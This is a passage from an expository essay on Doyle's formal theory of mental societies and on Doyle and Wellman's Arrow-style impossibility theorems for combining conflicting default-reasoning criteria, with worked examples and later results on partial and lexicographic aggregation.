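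### Whether the theory can be tested

Minsky gave each idea in the book its own page because, as Kirkus Reviews quoted him, he found a mind too complex for a narrative with a start and an end. The format made the book accessible but left readers unsure how to interpret the theory. The Los Angeles Times reviewer, in *Book Review : Reflections on Brains, Computers*, found the argument intriguing but could not tell whether Minsky was offering a useful analogy or describing actual structures in the brain. In 2003, *Examining the Society of Mind* reported that few people had tried to implement much of the theory despite the book's popularity. One difficulty was that Minsky had presented it in fragments and at several levels of detail.

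In stating the principle of noncompromise, for example, Minsky does not specify how to measure an agency's strength or how quickly a dispute reduces it. As evidence for the principle, he points out that people can easily ignore small distractions while their work is going well but give in to them once it runs into trouble. However, a mind with no subagents would behave the same way if it dropped activities that had stopped being productive.

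Minsky had an answer to such complaints before the book appeared. In an early paper, he wrote that the details of a theory will miss the point if machines that use it cannot be made to think, and that he was offering his own theory to encourage others to work on the problem. Patrick Winston, in his introduction to Minsky's *Logical vs. Analogical or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990), blamed scientific and engineering education for leading people to expect a simple, compact explanation of intelligence. Minsky and Papert had argued in 1971 that one should prefer the simplest theory when there are several good ones, "not before one has any".

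These replies defend the book well as a source of ideas, and they explain why the theory has so many parts. They justify its vagueness less convincingly, because a theory can have hundreds of parts and still define each one exactly. Minsky acknowledged in 1988 that he had no formal theory of when large reasoning systems can work with relatively few connections between their parts. By then Jon Doyle had spent several years on a formal theory of mental societies.

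## Doyle's formal theory of mental societies, 1983 to 1989

Doyle, a computer scientist then at Carnegie Mellon University, published the first outline of his theory in *A Society of Mind* (1983), three years before Minsky's book appeared. AI researchers had already proposed many ways to build a mind out of parts, which ranged from very simple mechanisms to whole logical theories. Each proposal used its own notation, so it was hard to say how any two differed. Doyle (1983) offered a mathematical framework general enough to describe many of these proposals.

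### Admissible states

The framework starts with a set D of all the elements a mind could contain, such as beliefs, desires and rules. A state of the mind, S, is a subset of D. Every element belongs to at least one subagent, and a subagent's state is the part of S that belongs to it.

Each element also restricts which states may contain it. Doyle writes I(d) for the set of states that the element d allows. A state S is admissible if all its elements allow it, that is, if S ∈ I(d) for every d in S.

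Suppose a child's mind can contain only two elements, Builder's "stack" and Wrecker's "smash". "Stack" allows only states without "smash", while "smash" allows every state. The child can then stack, smash or do neither, but cannot do both. Any element in a state can rule that state out by itself.

However, an element restricts only the states that contain it, so a mind can also avoid a restriction by leaving out the element that imposes it. The empty state is always admissible because it contains no elements to restrict it. Arrow's theorem assumes a fixed list of voters, whereas in Doyle's framework choosing a state also means choosing the society's members.

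The framework also lets a subagent have a view of what another subagent contains, even an incomplete or wrong one. This fits Minsky's agencies, which use each other without understanding each other.

### Default rules and the Nixon example

Doyle used the framework mainly to study default rules, which permit a conclusion as long as nothing believed contradicts it. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird will assume Tweety can fly, then drop the assumption on learning that Tweety is a penguin. In ordinary logic, a new premise never removes an old conclusion, so researchers needed another account of this kind of reasoning.

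Doyle's default rules have the form "A without B gives C". If a state contains everything in A and nothing in B, it must also contain everything in C. B lists the exceptions, so the mind only has to check whether certain elements are present. In *Reasoned Assumptions and Rational Psychology*, Doyle (1994) criticized rival theories, including one he had helped create, for replacing this quick check with a test of logical consistency that may be impossible to compute.

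Default rules can conflict. In a standard example, Quakers are typically pacifists, Republicans typically are not, and Richard Nixon was both. In Doyle's form, the two rules are:

- **Quaker rule:** "Nixon is a Quaker" without "Nixon is not a pacifist" gives "Nixon is a pacifist".
- **Republican rule:** "Nixon is a Republican" without "Nixon is a pacifist" gives "Nixon is not a pacifist".

A mind that contains both rules and both facts about Nixon has four possible states.

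| Conclusions in the state | Quaker rule | Republican rule | Admissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | applies, but its conclusion is missing | applies, but its conclusion is missing | No |
| Pacifist | applies | defeated by its exception | Yes |
| Not a pacifist | defeated by its exception | applies | Yes |
| Both | defeated by its exception | defeated by its exception | Yes |

The last state is admissible because each conclusion is an exception to the other rule, and neither rule treats the conclusions as contradictory. Doyle excludes it with a further condition, groundedness. Every element must either be part of what the mind started with or follow from it, without circular reasoning, by rules that apply in the final state. When both conclusions are present, neither rule applies, so nothing supports either conclusion. That leaves two grounded states, and in each of them one rule applies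 and blocks the other.

The rules don't favour either of these states. A mind that worked out its conclusions afresh each time could therefore call Nixon a pacifist today and deny it tomorrow, without having learned anything. Doyle suggested having the mind choose at random, so that it could find out how sure it was of something by asking itself the same question repeatedly and seeing how often the answer changed. If both states were equally likely, it would call Nixon a pacifist about half the time.

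In *On Universal Theories of Defaults*, Doyle (1988) thought it unrealistic to expect a designer to remove such conflicts in advance, because the purpose of a default is to avoid checking everything beforehand. A system that combines the knowledge of several experts will also inherit their disagreements. Doyle compared this to a family on holiday with medicines from several doctors, where each medicine carries a warning against taking it with the others.

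### Invitations to a party

Doyle (1985) connected default rules with economics in *Reasoned Assumptions and Pareto Optimality* by imagining a group of people drawing up a guest list. Each has one conditional wish, such as "if we invite Ann and not Bob, we should invite Carol". Each prefers any list that meets their condition to any list that doesn't, and is otherwise indifferent. These wishes have the same form as Doyle's default rules. He proved that the admissible lists are exactly the Pareto optimal ones, meaning those where no change could make one person better off without making another worse off.

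This result is of little use for understanding conflict, because inviting everybody meets every condition of this kind. The optimal lists are therefore those that leave nobody dissatisfied. Believing both conclusions about Nixon satisfies both rules in the same weak sense.

Doyle's other result deals with real conflict between rules. Suppose each rule also prefers states in which it applies to states in which an exception defeats it. Doyle proved that every grounded state is then Pareto optimal among the grounded states the mind could reach from the same starting point. In the Nixon example, moving from "pacifist" to "not a pacifist" helps the Republican rule only by defeating the Quaker rule. In 1994, Doyle still did not know whether the converse was true.

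Pareto optimality is a weak requirement for a mind. It does not determine which of the two conclusions about Nixon to accept, and a mind that always sided with the Quaker rule would also satisfy it. Doyle added that an agent of this kind violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, since its conclusions depend on its complete set of reasons. He did not consider this a defect, because defaults are supposed to give way to other information.

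The two rules about Nixon may not be rival subagents. Nixon either was or wasn't a pacifist, and someone who knew enough about him would need neither rule. That makes the rules look more like specialists with a shared goal.

Doyle answers that a default expresses a preference about what to believe, which can differ from an estimate of what is true. He gives the example of a visitor to an army base who needs directions but can't read rank insignia. The visitor does well to assume that any soldier is a colonel. The assumption is probably false, but it flatters the soldier, who may then be more helpful. So a belief can be worth adopting for reasons other than its truth, and two defaults might conflict over such reasons. But the conflict about Nixon seems to come from a shortage of facts, and the comparison with a divided group fits conflicting desires better.

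### Attitudes as tiny agents

Doyle (1988), in *Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government*, applied the comparison to mental attitudes in general, including desires. Suppose a mind contains a preference for sun over rain. Doyle represents the meaning of this preference as a ranking that puts sunny worlds above rainy ones and leaves every other pair of possibilities unranked. The ranking is incomplete, but it is transitive and consistent, so Doyle treats the attitude as a very simple rational agent with this one preference. When a mind's attitudes conflict, deciding what to do becomes formally the same problem as combining the preferences of a group.

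This step supplies the rankings that Minsky's agents lacked, but it does so by definition. Minsky's Eat competes with other agencies for control of the child, whereas a preference for sun over rain cannot act to bring about sunshine. The mathematics of group choice can still be applied to such preferences because it requires only rankings.

Members this small can together produce circular preferences even though each ranks only two options, whereas each of the foraging animal's three drives ranked all three places. One attitude can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. The mind can act consistently only if it leaves out at least one of them.

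| Attitude left out | Remaining order | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C | A |
| A over B | B, C, A | B |
| B over C | C, A, B | C |

All three selections are Pareto optimal, because the mind could satisfy the missing attitude only by leaving one of the others unsatisfied. This mind's choice depends on which attitude it ignores, whereas the foraging animal's depended on the order in which it made its comparisons.

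Doyle calls the general task rational representation, which means finding a rational set of attitudes to stand for a collection that may be inconsistent. Such a set always exists if there are no conditions on how the mind finds it, since the mind could ignore all its attitudes. But under conditions like Arrow's, no method can guarantee one. When rational representations exist, there may be more than one, as in the table, with each satisfying some attitudes at the expense of others.

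Doyle (1989), in *Constructive Belief and Rational Representation*, compared the selected beliefs to the elected officers of a political organization, who represent its members. The selection can change from one action to the next, even if the underlying beliefs stay the same. An observer would then see inconsistent behaviour and might invent elaborate excuses for it or conclude that the agent doesn't know what it thinks. The agent can reduce this inconsistency by changing its selection as little as possible each time, but it cannot avoid selecting. An agent that merely lacks information can sometimes refuse to guess, while one with conflicting beliefs still needs some basis for action.

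### The self-image and who selects it

A mind can also use its selected attitudes to represent itself to itself. Doyle calls the part of the mind that holds these attitudes the self-image, or ME. It may contain fewer attitudes than the whole mind if the mind has left out some that conflict, or more if the mind has added assumptions to fill gaps. Doyle compares the full collection of attitudes to Freud's id, the self-image to the ego, and the rules that connect them to the superego.

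The same mind may have different self-images for different decisions. In 1983, Doyle considered Minsky's suggestion that people change abruptly when a new subagent takes control. He proposed measuring how abrupt a change is by comparing the contents of the old and new subagents. If they differ by no more than about seven elements, the person has only shifted attention, while a larger difference would be a change of self.

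In Doyle's theory, something has to select the attitudes that make up a mind's self-image, so the self-image does not explain how the mind resolves its conflicts. Preferences about preferences might select the attitudes, but Doyle acknowledged that these preferences can conflict too. Doyle suggested reserving some of these decisions for a small set of preferences, simple enough for the mind to keep consistent. This prevents an endless series of further preferences, but the power it gives a few attitudes over the rest still needs justification.

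### Architectures as systems of government

Doyle argued that political theory is about how to act when members disagree, and that what AI researchers call an architecture is a mind's system of government. Doyle matched several existing methods of default reasoning with principles of group choice:

- A cautious system draws a conclusion only when all the relevant rules agree on it, which corresponds to unanimity.
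- A bolder system follows as many rules as it consistently can, which corresponds to Pareto optimality.
- Some programs pick one applicable rule and ignore the others, which corresponds to dictatorship, although such a program may pick a different rule next time.

None of these is best in every situation. Doyle imagines a doctor who knows that a patient has one of several diseases but not which one, and the treatment for each disease is harmful to patients with the others. If the side effects are severe and the patient is likely to recover without treatment, the doctor should wait. If the side effects are mild, a guess is reasonable. If the side effects are severe and the patient will do badly without treatment, the doctor can only guess.

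Doyle also proposed a way of comparing systems of government. One agent is more rational than another if, when both have the same knowledge, its choices take account of everything in the other's chosen preferences and possibly more. By this standard, a mind that acts on two of the three attitudes in the circle is more rational than one that acts on only one of those two, but neither more nor less rational than one that acts on a different pair. A more rational agent may still get worse results on a particular occasion, much as a chess program that looks further ahead may abandon a correct move. Doyle left the ranking of actual architectures to others.

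Some methods that would be unacceptable in a society may be harmless in a mind. AI programs often restore consistency by deleting beliefs, which Doyle compares to killing, exiling or brainwashing dissenters. Many programs also let specific rules override general ones, which would resemble unequal political power among people. Even without the moral objection, a mind must still choose which belief to delete, and Doyle thought that this choice would need the same kind of justification as in a group.

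### Mental constitutions

Doyle (1989), in *Mental Constitutions and Limited Rationality*, described minds as having constitutions similar to those of governments. A mental constitution restricts the states a mind may be in. One part is fixed and sets minimum standards of consistency and the conclusions the mind must draw automatically. The other part consists of rules the agent can adopt or abandon, such as individual defaults. A legal state must meet the fixed standards and satisfy every rule it contains, so it is an admissible state with a fixed framework added.

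Such restrictions can interfere with good reasoning. If a mind has to hold one belief exactly when it lacks another, adopting the second belief removes the first, whether or not the mind intended this. Doyle uses the story of Ulysses to explain why an agent might accept restrictions anyway. Ulysses wanted to listen to the Sirens but knew that their song would draw him to his death and that he would be unable to resist, so he had himself tied to the mast beforehand. Shefrin and Thaler's planner does much the same by banning a doer from borrowing.

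If a rule had forbidden the last swap, of the fruit tree for the thicket, the drives would also have refused to swap the tree for the berry bush, since two of the three prefer the tree. The foraging animal would then have kept the tree without giving anything up. All three drives prefer this to giving something up to keep the tree, so they would all have voted for the rule in advance.

At the last offer, however, safety and curiosity would still favour the swap and want to repeal the rule. The rule helps only if they can't repeal it then. Doyle wanted agents to be able to amend their own constitutions, but an agent that could do so at any time would lose the protection that the ropes gave Ulysses.

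Doyle argued that an agent's constitution can limit its rationality however much computing power it has. Decision theory accepts any complete and consistent set of beliefs and preferences, but a constitution may forbid some of them. Researchers often attributed limited rationality instead to a shortage of time, memory or computing power, so that an agent with unlimited resources would be perfectly rational.

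The argument is stronger for some constitutions than for others. One reason Doyle gives for having a constitution is that it saves an agent from repeatedly working out the long-term consequences of its actions. That reason would disappear if the agent had unlimited computing power. Ulysses, however, already knew the consequences, and his difficulty was that the song would overpower him anyway. Doyle also mentions a limit that comes from dividing a mind into simpler parts, which is that the parts' preferences may be impossible to reconcile, as he and Michael Wellman had set out to prove.

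## Doyle and Wellman's impossibility theorem, 1989 to 1991

In 1988, Doyle suspected that no single method could resolve every conflict among default rules. Arrow's theorem suggested this, but he could not yet show that its conditions, which were meant for groups of people, also suit a single reasoner. Doyle and Wellman made that case at a conference in 1989 and in a longer article in 1991. By then AI researchers had many theories of default reasoning. Each supplied a criterion for preferring some conclusions to others, and none covered every consideration. Doyle and Wellman asked whether a machine could automatically combine all such criteria into a single rational one.

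The criteria do conflict. In the Yale shooting problem, a standard puzzle of the time, someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at Fred, who is alive. Loaded guns normally stay loaded and living people normally stay alive, but here one of these defaults must fail, and the defaults don't determine which. Researchers proposed further criteria for choosing between them, based on causes or the order of events. Doyle and Wellman expected that someone would always find a new puzzle that the latest criteria could not handle.

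In another of their examples, a forecast of whether a baseball team will win today, specificity can conflict with sample size. The team is playing at home with a certain pitcher and a certain fielder. Past games that match on all three points are the most specific evidence, but there may be so few that the record of all home games is more reliable. Ethics can also conflict with statistics, as when a bank's figures support refusing loans to a whole neighbourhood.

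Doyle had already doubted that a designer could settle all such conflicts in advance, and every new criterion may add more. He and Wellman therefore looked for an aggregation rule that would settle conflicts as they arose.

### How a criterion becomes a ranking

Doyle and Wellman used a framework from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, in which each criterion ranks models, which are descriptions of ways the world might be. In the shooting puzzle, one criterion ranks models in which the gun stays loaded above models in which it unloads itself, and another ranks models in which Fred survives above models in which he dies.

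A ranking of models determines what to conclude from a premise P. The reasoner takes the models in which P is true and keeps those that no other such model outranks. It then concludes whatever is true in every model it has kept. Learning that Tweety is a penguin removes the models in which Tweety flies, so the reasoner no longer concludes that Tweety can fly.

A criterion can also rank the reasoner's own mental states, including its beliefs and its arguments for them. Such a ranking can express a preference for having no opinion about something, which a ranking of possible states of the world cannot. The theorems also hold for mental states, as long as no state contains both a belief and its opposite.

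The criteria correspond to Arrow's voters, and the models or mental states to the candidates. A criterion can be as broad as "prefer specific evidence" or as narrow as a single default rule. Unlike Arrow's voters, who rank all the options, a criterion can leave some pairs unranked.

### The five conditions

Below, a ≥ᵢ b means that criterion i ranks a at least as high as b, and a >ᵢ b means that it ranks a strictly above b. The same signs without a subscript denote the overall ranking.

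| Condition | Formal statement |
|---|---|
| Collective rationality | For every list R₁, …, Rₙ of transitive rankings, complete or not, the rule returns one transitive ranking R |
| Unanimity | If a >ᵢ b for some i, and b >ⱼ a for no j, then a > b |
| Independence | How R ranks a and b depends only on how R₁, …, Rₙ rank a and b |
| No dictator | There is no i such that a >ᵢ b always implies a > b, whatever the other rankings are |
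| Conflict resolution | If a ≥ᵢ b for some i, then a ≥ b or b ≥ a |

Some of these conditions are appealing in politics because they are fair to people, but fairness doesn't apply to default rules. Doyle and Wellman therefore defended each condition on the grounds of good reasoning or good engineering.

Collective rationality requires the rule to accept any rankings. This keeps the system modular, so a designer who discovers a new criterion can add it without rebuilding the rest. Doyle and Wellman justify unanimity only by saying that it would be hard to defend reversing a preference that no criterion opposes.

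Doyle and Wellman give two arguments for independence. One is that ruling out models that were not among the best should leave the conclusions unchanged. Any fixed ranking of all the models already has that property, so the argument matters only for a mind that recombines its criteria for each set of models it considers.

Their other argument concerns misreporting, which they illustrate with Br'er Rabbit, who begs his captor not to throw him into the briar patch because he wants to go there. Default rules do not misreport deliberately, but the argument still matters to a designer. If a false ranking would serve a criterion better than its true one, the true ranking is a poor guide to the criterion's effect on the overall result. Doyle and Wellman admit that working programs often violate independence anyway, because the programs compare only the alternatives they have explicitly represented.

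The ban on dictators is partly a description of the problem. Every known criterion covers only some considerations, so letting one decide everything would mean treating it as a complete theory, which nobody had. A dictator would also defeat the purpose of having separate criteria. Doyle and Wellman do not object in principle to a single criterion for a problem that people fully understand.

Conflict resolution requires the overall ranking to compare any two options that some criterion compares, though it may rank them as tied. If models in which Nixon is a pacifist tie with models in which he is not, the reasoner draws no conclusion about his pacifism. The conference version of the paper required the overall ranking to have a strict preference between any two options wherever some criterion had one.

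Doyle and Wellman use the example of a hungry donkey to show why a mind cannot leave every conflict unresolved. The donkey prefers near food to distant food and apples to hay, and it can eat a nearby bale of hay or walk to a more distant bucket of apples. If it refuses to decide, it starves. But the donkey could pick one food at random without ranking the two. *Representing and Aggregating Conflicting Beliefs* argues that a complete ranking is too much to ask of a group, because its members will almost certainly disagree. These objections make conflict resolution the easiest of the five conditions to question.

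### Theorem 1 and Arrow's proof

Theorem 1 is Arrow's theorem applied to models. If there are more than two models and all rankings are complete, no aggregation rule satisfies the first four conditions. Conflict resolution holds automatically when all rankings are complete.

The article's printed definition of a dictator uses "at least as high" instead of "strictly higher", so the whole would also have to share a dictator's ties. Under that definition the theorem is false, because a lexicographic rule meets all four conditions. Its top criterion is not a dictator, since lower criteria break its ties. The table above defines a dictator by strict preferences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does.

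The foraging animal's three drives illustrate why the theorem holds. Hunger ranked the tree (A), the bush (B) and the thicket (C) in the order A, B, C, safety ranked them B, C, A, and curiosity ranked them C, A, B. Suppose the animal's rule meets the first three conditions and follows any preference that hunger and curiosity share.

1. Hunger and curiosity both rank A over B, so the animal does too.
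2. Only curiosity ranks C over B. If the animal ranks C over B, curiosity has won against both other drives.
3. If the animal does not rank C over B, it ranks B at least as high as C. Since it ranks A over B, it must also rank A over C. Only hunger ranks A over C, so hunger has won against both other drives.

Either way, one drive has overruled the other two, and a drive that can do this for one pair can do it for every pair. Suppose hunger can always get A ranked over C when the other two drives prefer C. Now let hunger rank A, C, B, while the other drives put C above both A and B. The animal ranks A over C because of hunger's power, and C over B because all the drives agree, so it ranks A over B. The argument works however safety and curiosity compare A with B, so by independence hunger always gets A ranked over B when it prefers A. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs, which makes hunger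 a dictator.

The full proof starts with the group of all the criteria, whose shared preference becomes the overall preference by unanimity, and splits the group in the same way until a single criterion remains.

### Theorem 2: six default rules

Theorem 2 shows that no rule can combine every set of defaults into a complete ranking while meeting unanimity, independence and the ban on dictators. Arrow's theorem alone does not establish this, because it assumes that voters may have any ranking. Default rules are much simpler than people, so their rankings might have been limited to ones that can be combined without violating these conditions.

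Doyle and Wellman read a default of the form "A without B gives C" as sorting mental states into three levels. The top level contains states in which the mind has properly drawn the conclusion, and states in which A is missing, so the default does not apply. The middle level contains states in which an exception from B blocks the default. The bottom level contains states in which the default applies but the mind has failed to draw the conclusion.

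Doyle and Wellman need only the simplest defaults for their proof, those that conclude some proposition R unless the mind already believes its opposite. Such a default ranks believing R highest, believing the opposite of R next, and having no view last. The table shows what three mental states, X, Y and Z, contain about six unrelated propositions.

| Default about | State X | State Y | State Z | Ranking by this default |
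|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | no view | opposite | R₁ | Z, Y, X |
| R₂ | no view | R₂ | opposite | Y, Z, X |
| R₃ | R₃ | no view | opposite | X, Z, Y |
| R₄ | opposite | no view | R₄ | Z, X, Y |
| R₅ | R₅ | opposite | no view | X, Y, Z |
| R₆ | opposite | R₆ | no view | Y, X, Z |

The last column contains all six ways to rank three options without ties. If a fixed fact limits the mind to these three states, a rule that can handle every set of defaults must also handle every combination of strict rankings, which is as wide a range of inputs as Arrow's theorem requires. For instance, the defaults about R₅, R₂ and R₄ rank the states in the same pattern as hunger, safety and curiosity, so majority voting among them would produce a cycle.

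The construction is artificial, since few minds would have only three possible states, each mixing views on six unrelated propositions. Theorem 2 proves that no method works for every set of defaults, but it leaves open how often an ordinary reasoner's defaults would cause trouble.

### Theorem 3: criteria that leave options unranked

Real criteria often leave some pairs of options unranked. Theorem 3 shows that even when rankings may be incomplete, no aggregation rule satisfies all five conditions.

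Doyle and Wellman only sketch the proof. They observe that Arrow's argument does not require complete rankings from the individual criteria, and that it requires the whole to rank a pair only where some criterion ranks it. Step 3 of the example above requires such a ranking. The animal does not rank C over B, and conflict resolution guarantees that it ranks the two somehow, because all three drives rank them. It must therefore rank B at least as high as C.

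The sketch is sound, but it omits a simpler and more damaging conflict. When criteria can leave pairs unranked, collective rationality, unanimity and independence are incompatible even if a dictator is allowed. The conflict can be shown with an animal that has only two drives, hunger and safety.

| Case | Hunger | Safety | What unanimity requires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger has no view of the thicket | A over B | B, C, A | B over C, and C over A | B over A |
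| Safety has no view of the thicket | A, C, B | B over A | A over C, and C over B | A over B |

In the first row, the animal doesn't know what food the thicket (C) holds, so hunger leaves it unranked and cannot oppose safety's ranking of it. Unanimity then requires the animal to adopt both of safety's comparisons involving the thicket, and transitivity puts the bush (B) over the tree (A). In the second row, the same reasoning favours hunger and puts the tree over the bush. But hunger prefers the tree to the bush in both rows, and safety prefers the reverse in both. Independence therefore requires the animal to rank the tree and the bush the same way in both rows, which contradicts these results.

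The cause is the wording of the unanimity condition, which counts a criterion that does not compare two options as not objecting. Theorem 3 is therefore true, but when criteria have such gaps, it gives no reason to blame the ban on dictators for the impossibility, because the other four conditions cannot all be met even if a dictator is allowed.

### Giving up conflict resolution

Most later work on incomplete rankings keeps independence and allows the combined ranking to leave some conflicts unresolved. Pini, Rossi and colleagues, in *Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences*, call conflict resolution "a very strong property to require". In one of their examples, a buyer who wants a large, cheap apartment might reasonably leave an 80-square-metre apartment for 100,000 euros unranked against a 50-square-metre one for 60,000.

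The simplest rule of this kind is the Pareto rule, which ranks two options only when every subagent agrees on their order. It meets independence and unanimity (the whole shares any preference that all the subagents share), and it has no dictator. Pini and colleagues point out that it makes every subagent a weak dictator, meaning that whenever the subagent ranks a over b, the whole either does the same or leaves the pair unranked. They prove that, with three or more options, any rule that meets unanimity and independence has at least one weak dictator if the whole's best options are all tied or its worst options are all tied.

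*Graph Aggregation (2016)* drops that restriction on the outcome but uses a stricter form of independence. Whether the whole ranks a at least as high as b may depend only on which subagents rank a at least as high as b. It may not depend on which of them also rank b at least as high as a, so a tie counts the same as a strict preference for a. With three or more options, the rules that remain are exactly the oligarchies. In an oligarchy, the whole ranks a at least as high as b only when every member of a fixed group of subagents does.

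If the group has one member, that member is a dictator, and if it includes every subagent, the result is the Pareto rule. The Pareto rule would leave all three of the foraging animal's places unranked, because on each pair of places, one drive disagrees with the other two.

Eisermann's *Arrovian Juntas* (2018) returns to ordinary independence and classifies every rule that satisfies both it and a milder form of unanimity. This unanimity applies only when every subagent ranks one option at least as high as the other, so a subagent with no view no longer counts as consenting. The milder condition allows many more arrangements. In one of Eisermann's examples, translated to the animal, hunger and safety decide when they agree, and hunger decides alone when safety is indifferent. When hunger is indifferent, safety also needs curiosity's agreement. In all other cases the animal leaves the pair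 unranked.

These arrangements still cannot satisfy conflict resolution. Apart from a trivial rule that ties everything, each gives at least one subagent a veto. Any pair that this subagent leaves unranked stays unranked for the whole agent, so conflict resolution fails whenever another subagent ranks that pair. Rewording unanimity therefore removes the contradiction between hunger and safety but doesn't produce a rule that settles every conflict among incomplete rankings.

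### Corollary 4 and dictators with limited powers

Doyle and Wellman's Corollary 4 covers rules that settle some conflicts and leave others open, which a designer might accept. If such a rule satisfies collective rationality, unanimity and independence, then one criterion is a dictator within any set of options where the rule settles every conflict. No rule meets those three conditions for criteria with gaps in their rankings, so the corollary is useful only when each criterion has a complete ranking. In that case, a designer must choose between leaving conflicts open and giving one criterion authority over the others.

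Doyle and Wellman wondered whether this authority could at least be local, with different "petty dictators" for different subjects. They cite a result by Sen showing that this can make preferences circular. Suppose hunger decides between A and B, and safety decides between C and D. From best to worst, hunger ranks the options D, A, B, C, and safety ranks them B, C, D, A. The animal must then rank A over B and C over D. Both drives rank B over C and D over A, so by unanimity the animal must too. Its preferences then run in a circle from A through B, C and D back to A.

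Doyle and Wellman still thought that a rule that left some conflicts unresolved might limit each dictator to particular subjects. Eisermann's classification rules this out for his form of unanimity. He proved that with three or more options, unanimity and independence force a rule to treat all pairs of options alike. A drive that always prevails on food must therefore also prevail on shelter, and a pattern of disagreement that the rule leaves unresolved for one pair must be left unresolved for every pair.

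### Why only lexicographic priority survives

A dictator decides only where it has a strict preference. Where it is indifferent, the same argument produces a second dictator, then a third where both are indifferent, and so on. The result is lexicographic priority, the fixed order that Minsky's five-year-old applied to the water jars. The name comes from alphabetical order, in which the second letters of two words matter only if the first letters are the same.

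Eisermann made this exact for complete rankings of three or more options. If the whole must also follow any preference that no subagent opposes, and be indifferent when all the subagents are, then n subagents have exactly n! possible rules, one for each order of priority among the subagents. In the foraging animal's case, only six rules satisfy these conditions, out of a total with more than 2,400 digits if we count every rule that assigns a preference order to each combination of the drives' rankings.

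In *Operators and laws for combining preference relations*, Andréka, Ryan and Schobbens reached a similar result for a more general form of priority. They proved that this form is the only way to combine preference relations that meets conditions like Arrow's. They also gave an algebra for priorities, in which two operations called "but" and "on the other hand" can express any arrangement of priorities.

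Gaps in the rankings also cause problems for lexicographic priority. Suppose the two-drive animal puts hunger first, but hunger doesn't rank the thicket against the tree or the bush. If safety decides those pairs, the animal prefers the tree to the bush, the bush to the thicket, and the thicket to the tree. One system of the time avoided such cycles by leaving a pair unranked whenever the top criterion did. Doyle and Wellman point out that this violates conflict resolution and sometimes unanimity.

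Courts use lexicographic priority successfully. The highest court that hears a case decides it, and since each case moves up a single line of courts, two courts of equal rank never have to settle the same dispute. Criteria for reasoning have no such natural order of authority. In the baseball forecast, specificity should only sometimes outweigh sample size. A reasoner that always puts specificity first will trust a record of three games over a record of three hundred, and one that always puts sample size first will keep ignoring what is special about today's game.

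Lexicographic priority cannot reproduce a simple majority vote. In a majority vote among three criteria on two options, any two criteria can outvote the third. Under a fixed priority order, the top criterion decides whenever it favors one option, even if all the others favor the other option. A designer who wants one criterion to outweigh another in some cases must therefore rank it higher, and it then prevails whenever the two conflict.

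Adding a criterion is also difficult because somebody has to decide where it ranks. If a system already has ten criteria in order, an eleventh could go in any of eleven places. Researchers who answered the Yale shooting problem with a theory of causes were in effect adding a new criterion at the top. This solves the problem, but the new criterion may be wrong in other cases, and nobody will notice the conflict because it always overrides the others.

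A lexicographic rule technically satisfies collective rationality, since it accepts whatever rankings the criteria have. But the condition was meant to let a designer add criteria without reconsidering the old ones, and lexicographic priority defeats that purpose. Doyle and Wellman concluded that designers could not expect to do much better than such fixed priorities while keeping the other conditions. They recommended that a system have some automatic way to handle conflicts, even an imperfect one, until people find the right resolution.

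### Doyle's own society of mind

Doyle and Wellman applied the theorem to the society of mind that Doyle had described in 1983. The subagents in that model correspond to default rules, which Theorem 2 covers. Doyle and Wellman concluded that this society must either contain a dictator or violate independence when it selects its states, but they drew no general conclusion about mental societies.

The violation of independence is the more likely of the two. Neither rule about Nixon always prevails, and Doyle had already accepted that such a mind violates independence. His own theory therefore allowed this kind of mind to do without a condition that he and Wellman treated as a requirement of rational reasoning.

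The conclusion also depends on how many levels a default has. The guests in Doyle's party example sorted guest lists into two levels. With two levels, ranking each list by the number of guests it satisfies passes every test. The totals always form a complete order, they respect unanimity, and no guest is a dictator. Independence also holds, because the difference between two lists' totals depends only on how many guests prefer each list.

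This solution does not apply to Doyle and Wellman's defaults because they have a middle level, for states in which an exception blocks the default. Doyle and Wellman had good reason to include that level, since without it a mind could satisfy both rules about Nixon by accepting both conclusions. But they acknowledge that there are other ways to turn defaults into preferences. The theorem therefore applies to Doyle's society only if its subagents prefer applying to being blocked by an exception.

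## Ways around the theorem and what each one costs

A mind can avoid Doyle and Wellman's theorem by giving up one of the theorem's five conditions, by combining information richer than rankings, or by acting without a ranking of its own. Doyle and Wellman considered several of these options in 1991, mainly for default rules. Some suit a mind with rival subagents better than they suit default rules or an electorate.

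### Adding up scores

The most direct escape is to use the strength of each subagent's preferences as well as their order. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to recommend adding these strengths together. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain it for a group of people. For a divided agent, its conditions are these:

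- Each subagent's preferences among gambles satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, so it has a cardinal utility function.
- The whole agent's preferences among gambles satisfy the same axioms.
- If every subagent ranks one gamble at least as high as another, the whole does too. If some subagent also ranks it strictly higher, so does the whole.

Harsanyi proved that such an agent must rank its options by a weighted sum of the subagents' utilities, w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ.

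To see why, suppose a predator has started watching the foraging animal's burrow, so safety now prefers the thicket (C) to the bush beside the burrow (B). Hunger scores the tree (A), the bush and the thicket at 10, 6 and 0, and safety scores them at 0, 5 and 9. Both drives score a bare hillside at 0, and this example leaves out curiosity.

1. A coin toss between the bush and the hillside is worth 3 to hunger and 2.5 to safety.
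2. A second gamble gives a 3/10 chance of the tree, a 5/18 chance of the thicket, and otherwise the hillside. It is also worth 3 to hunger and 2.5 to safety.
3. Both drives are indifferent between the two gambles, so the whole animal must be indifferent too.
4. If the hillside is worth 0 to the whole animal, half the value of the bush must therefore equal 3/10 of the value of the tree plus 5/18 of the value of the thicket.
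5. Call the value of the tree 10w and the value of the thicket 9v. The value of the bush must then be 6w + 5v, which is hunger's score times one weight plus safety's score times another.

The theorem doesn't determine how large the weights should be. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary, so doubling all of hunger's scores leaves its preferences unchanged. However, the doubling changes what the animal does.

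| Place | Hunger | Safety | Sum | Sum with hunger doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree (A) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Bush (B) | 6 | 5 | 11 | 17 |
| Thicket (C) | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The animal goes to the bush on the first scale and to the tree on the second. If hunger's scores were less than two-thirds of their original size, it would go to the thicket. Any of the three places can win, so whatever sets the scales also determines where the animal goes.

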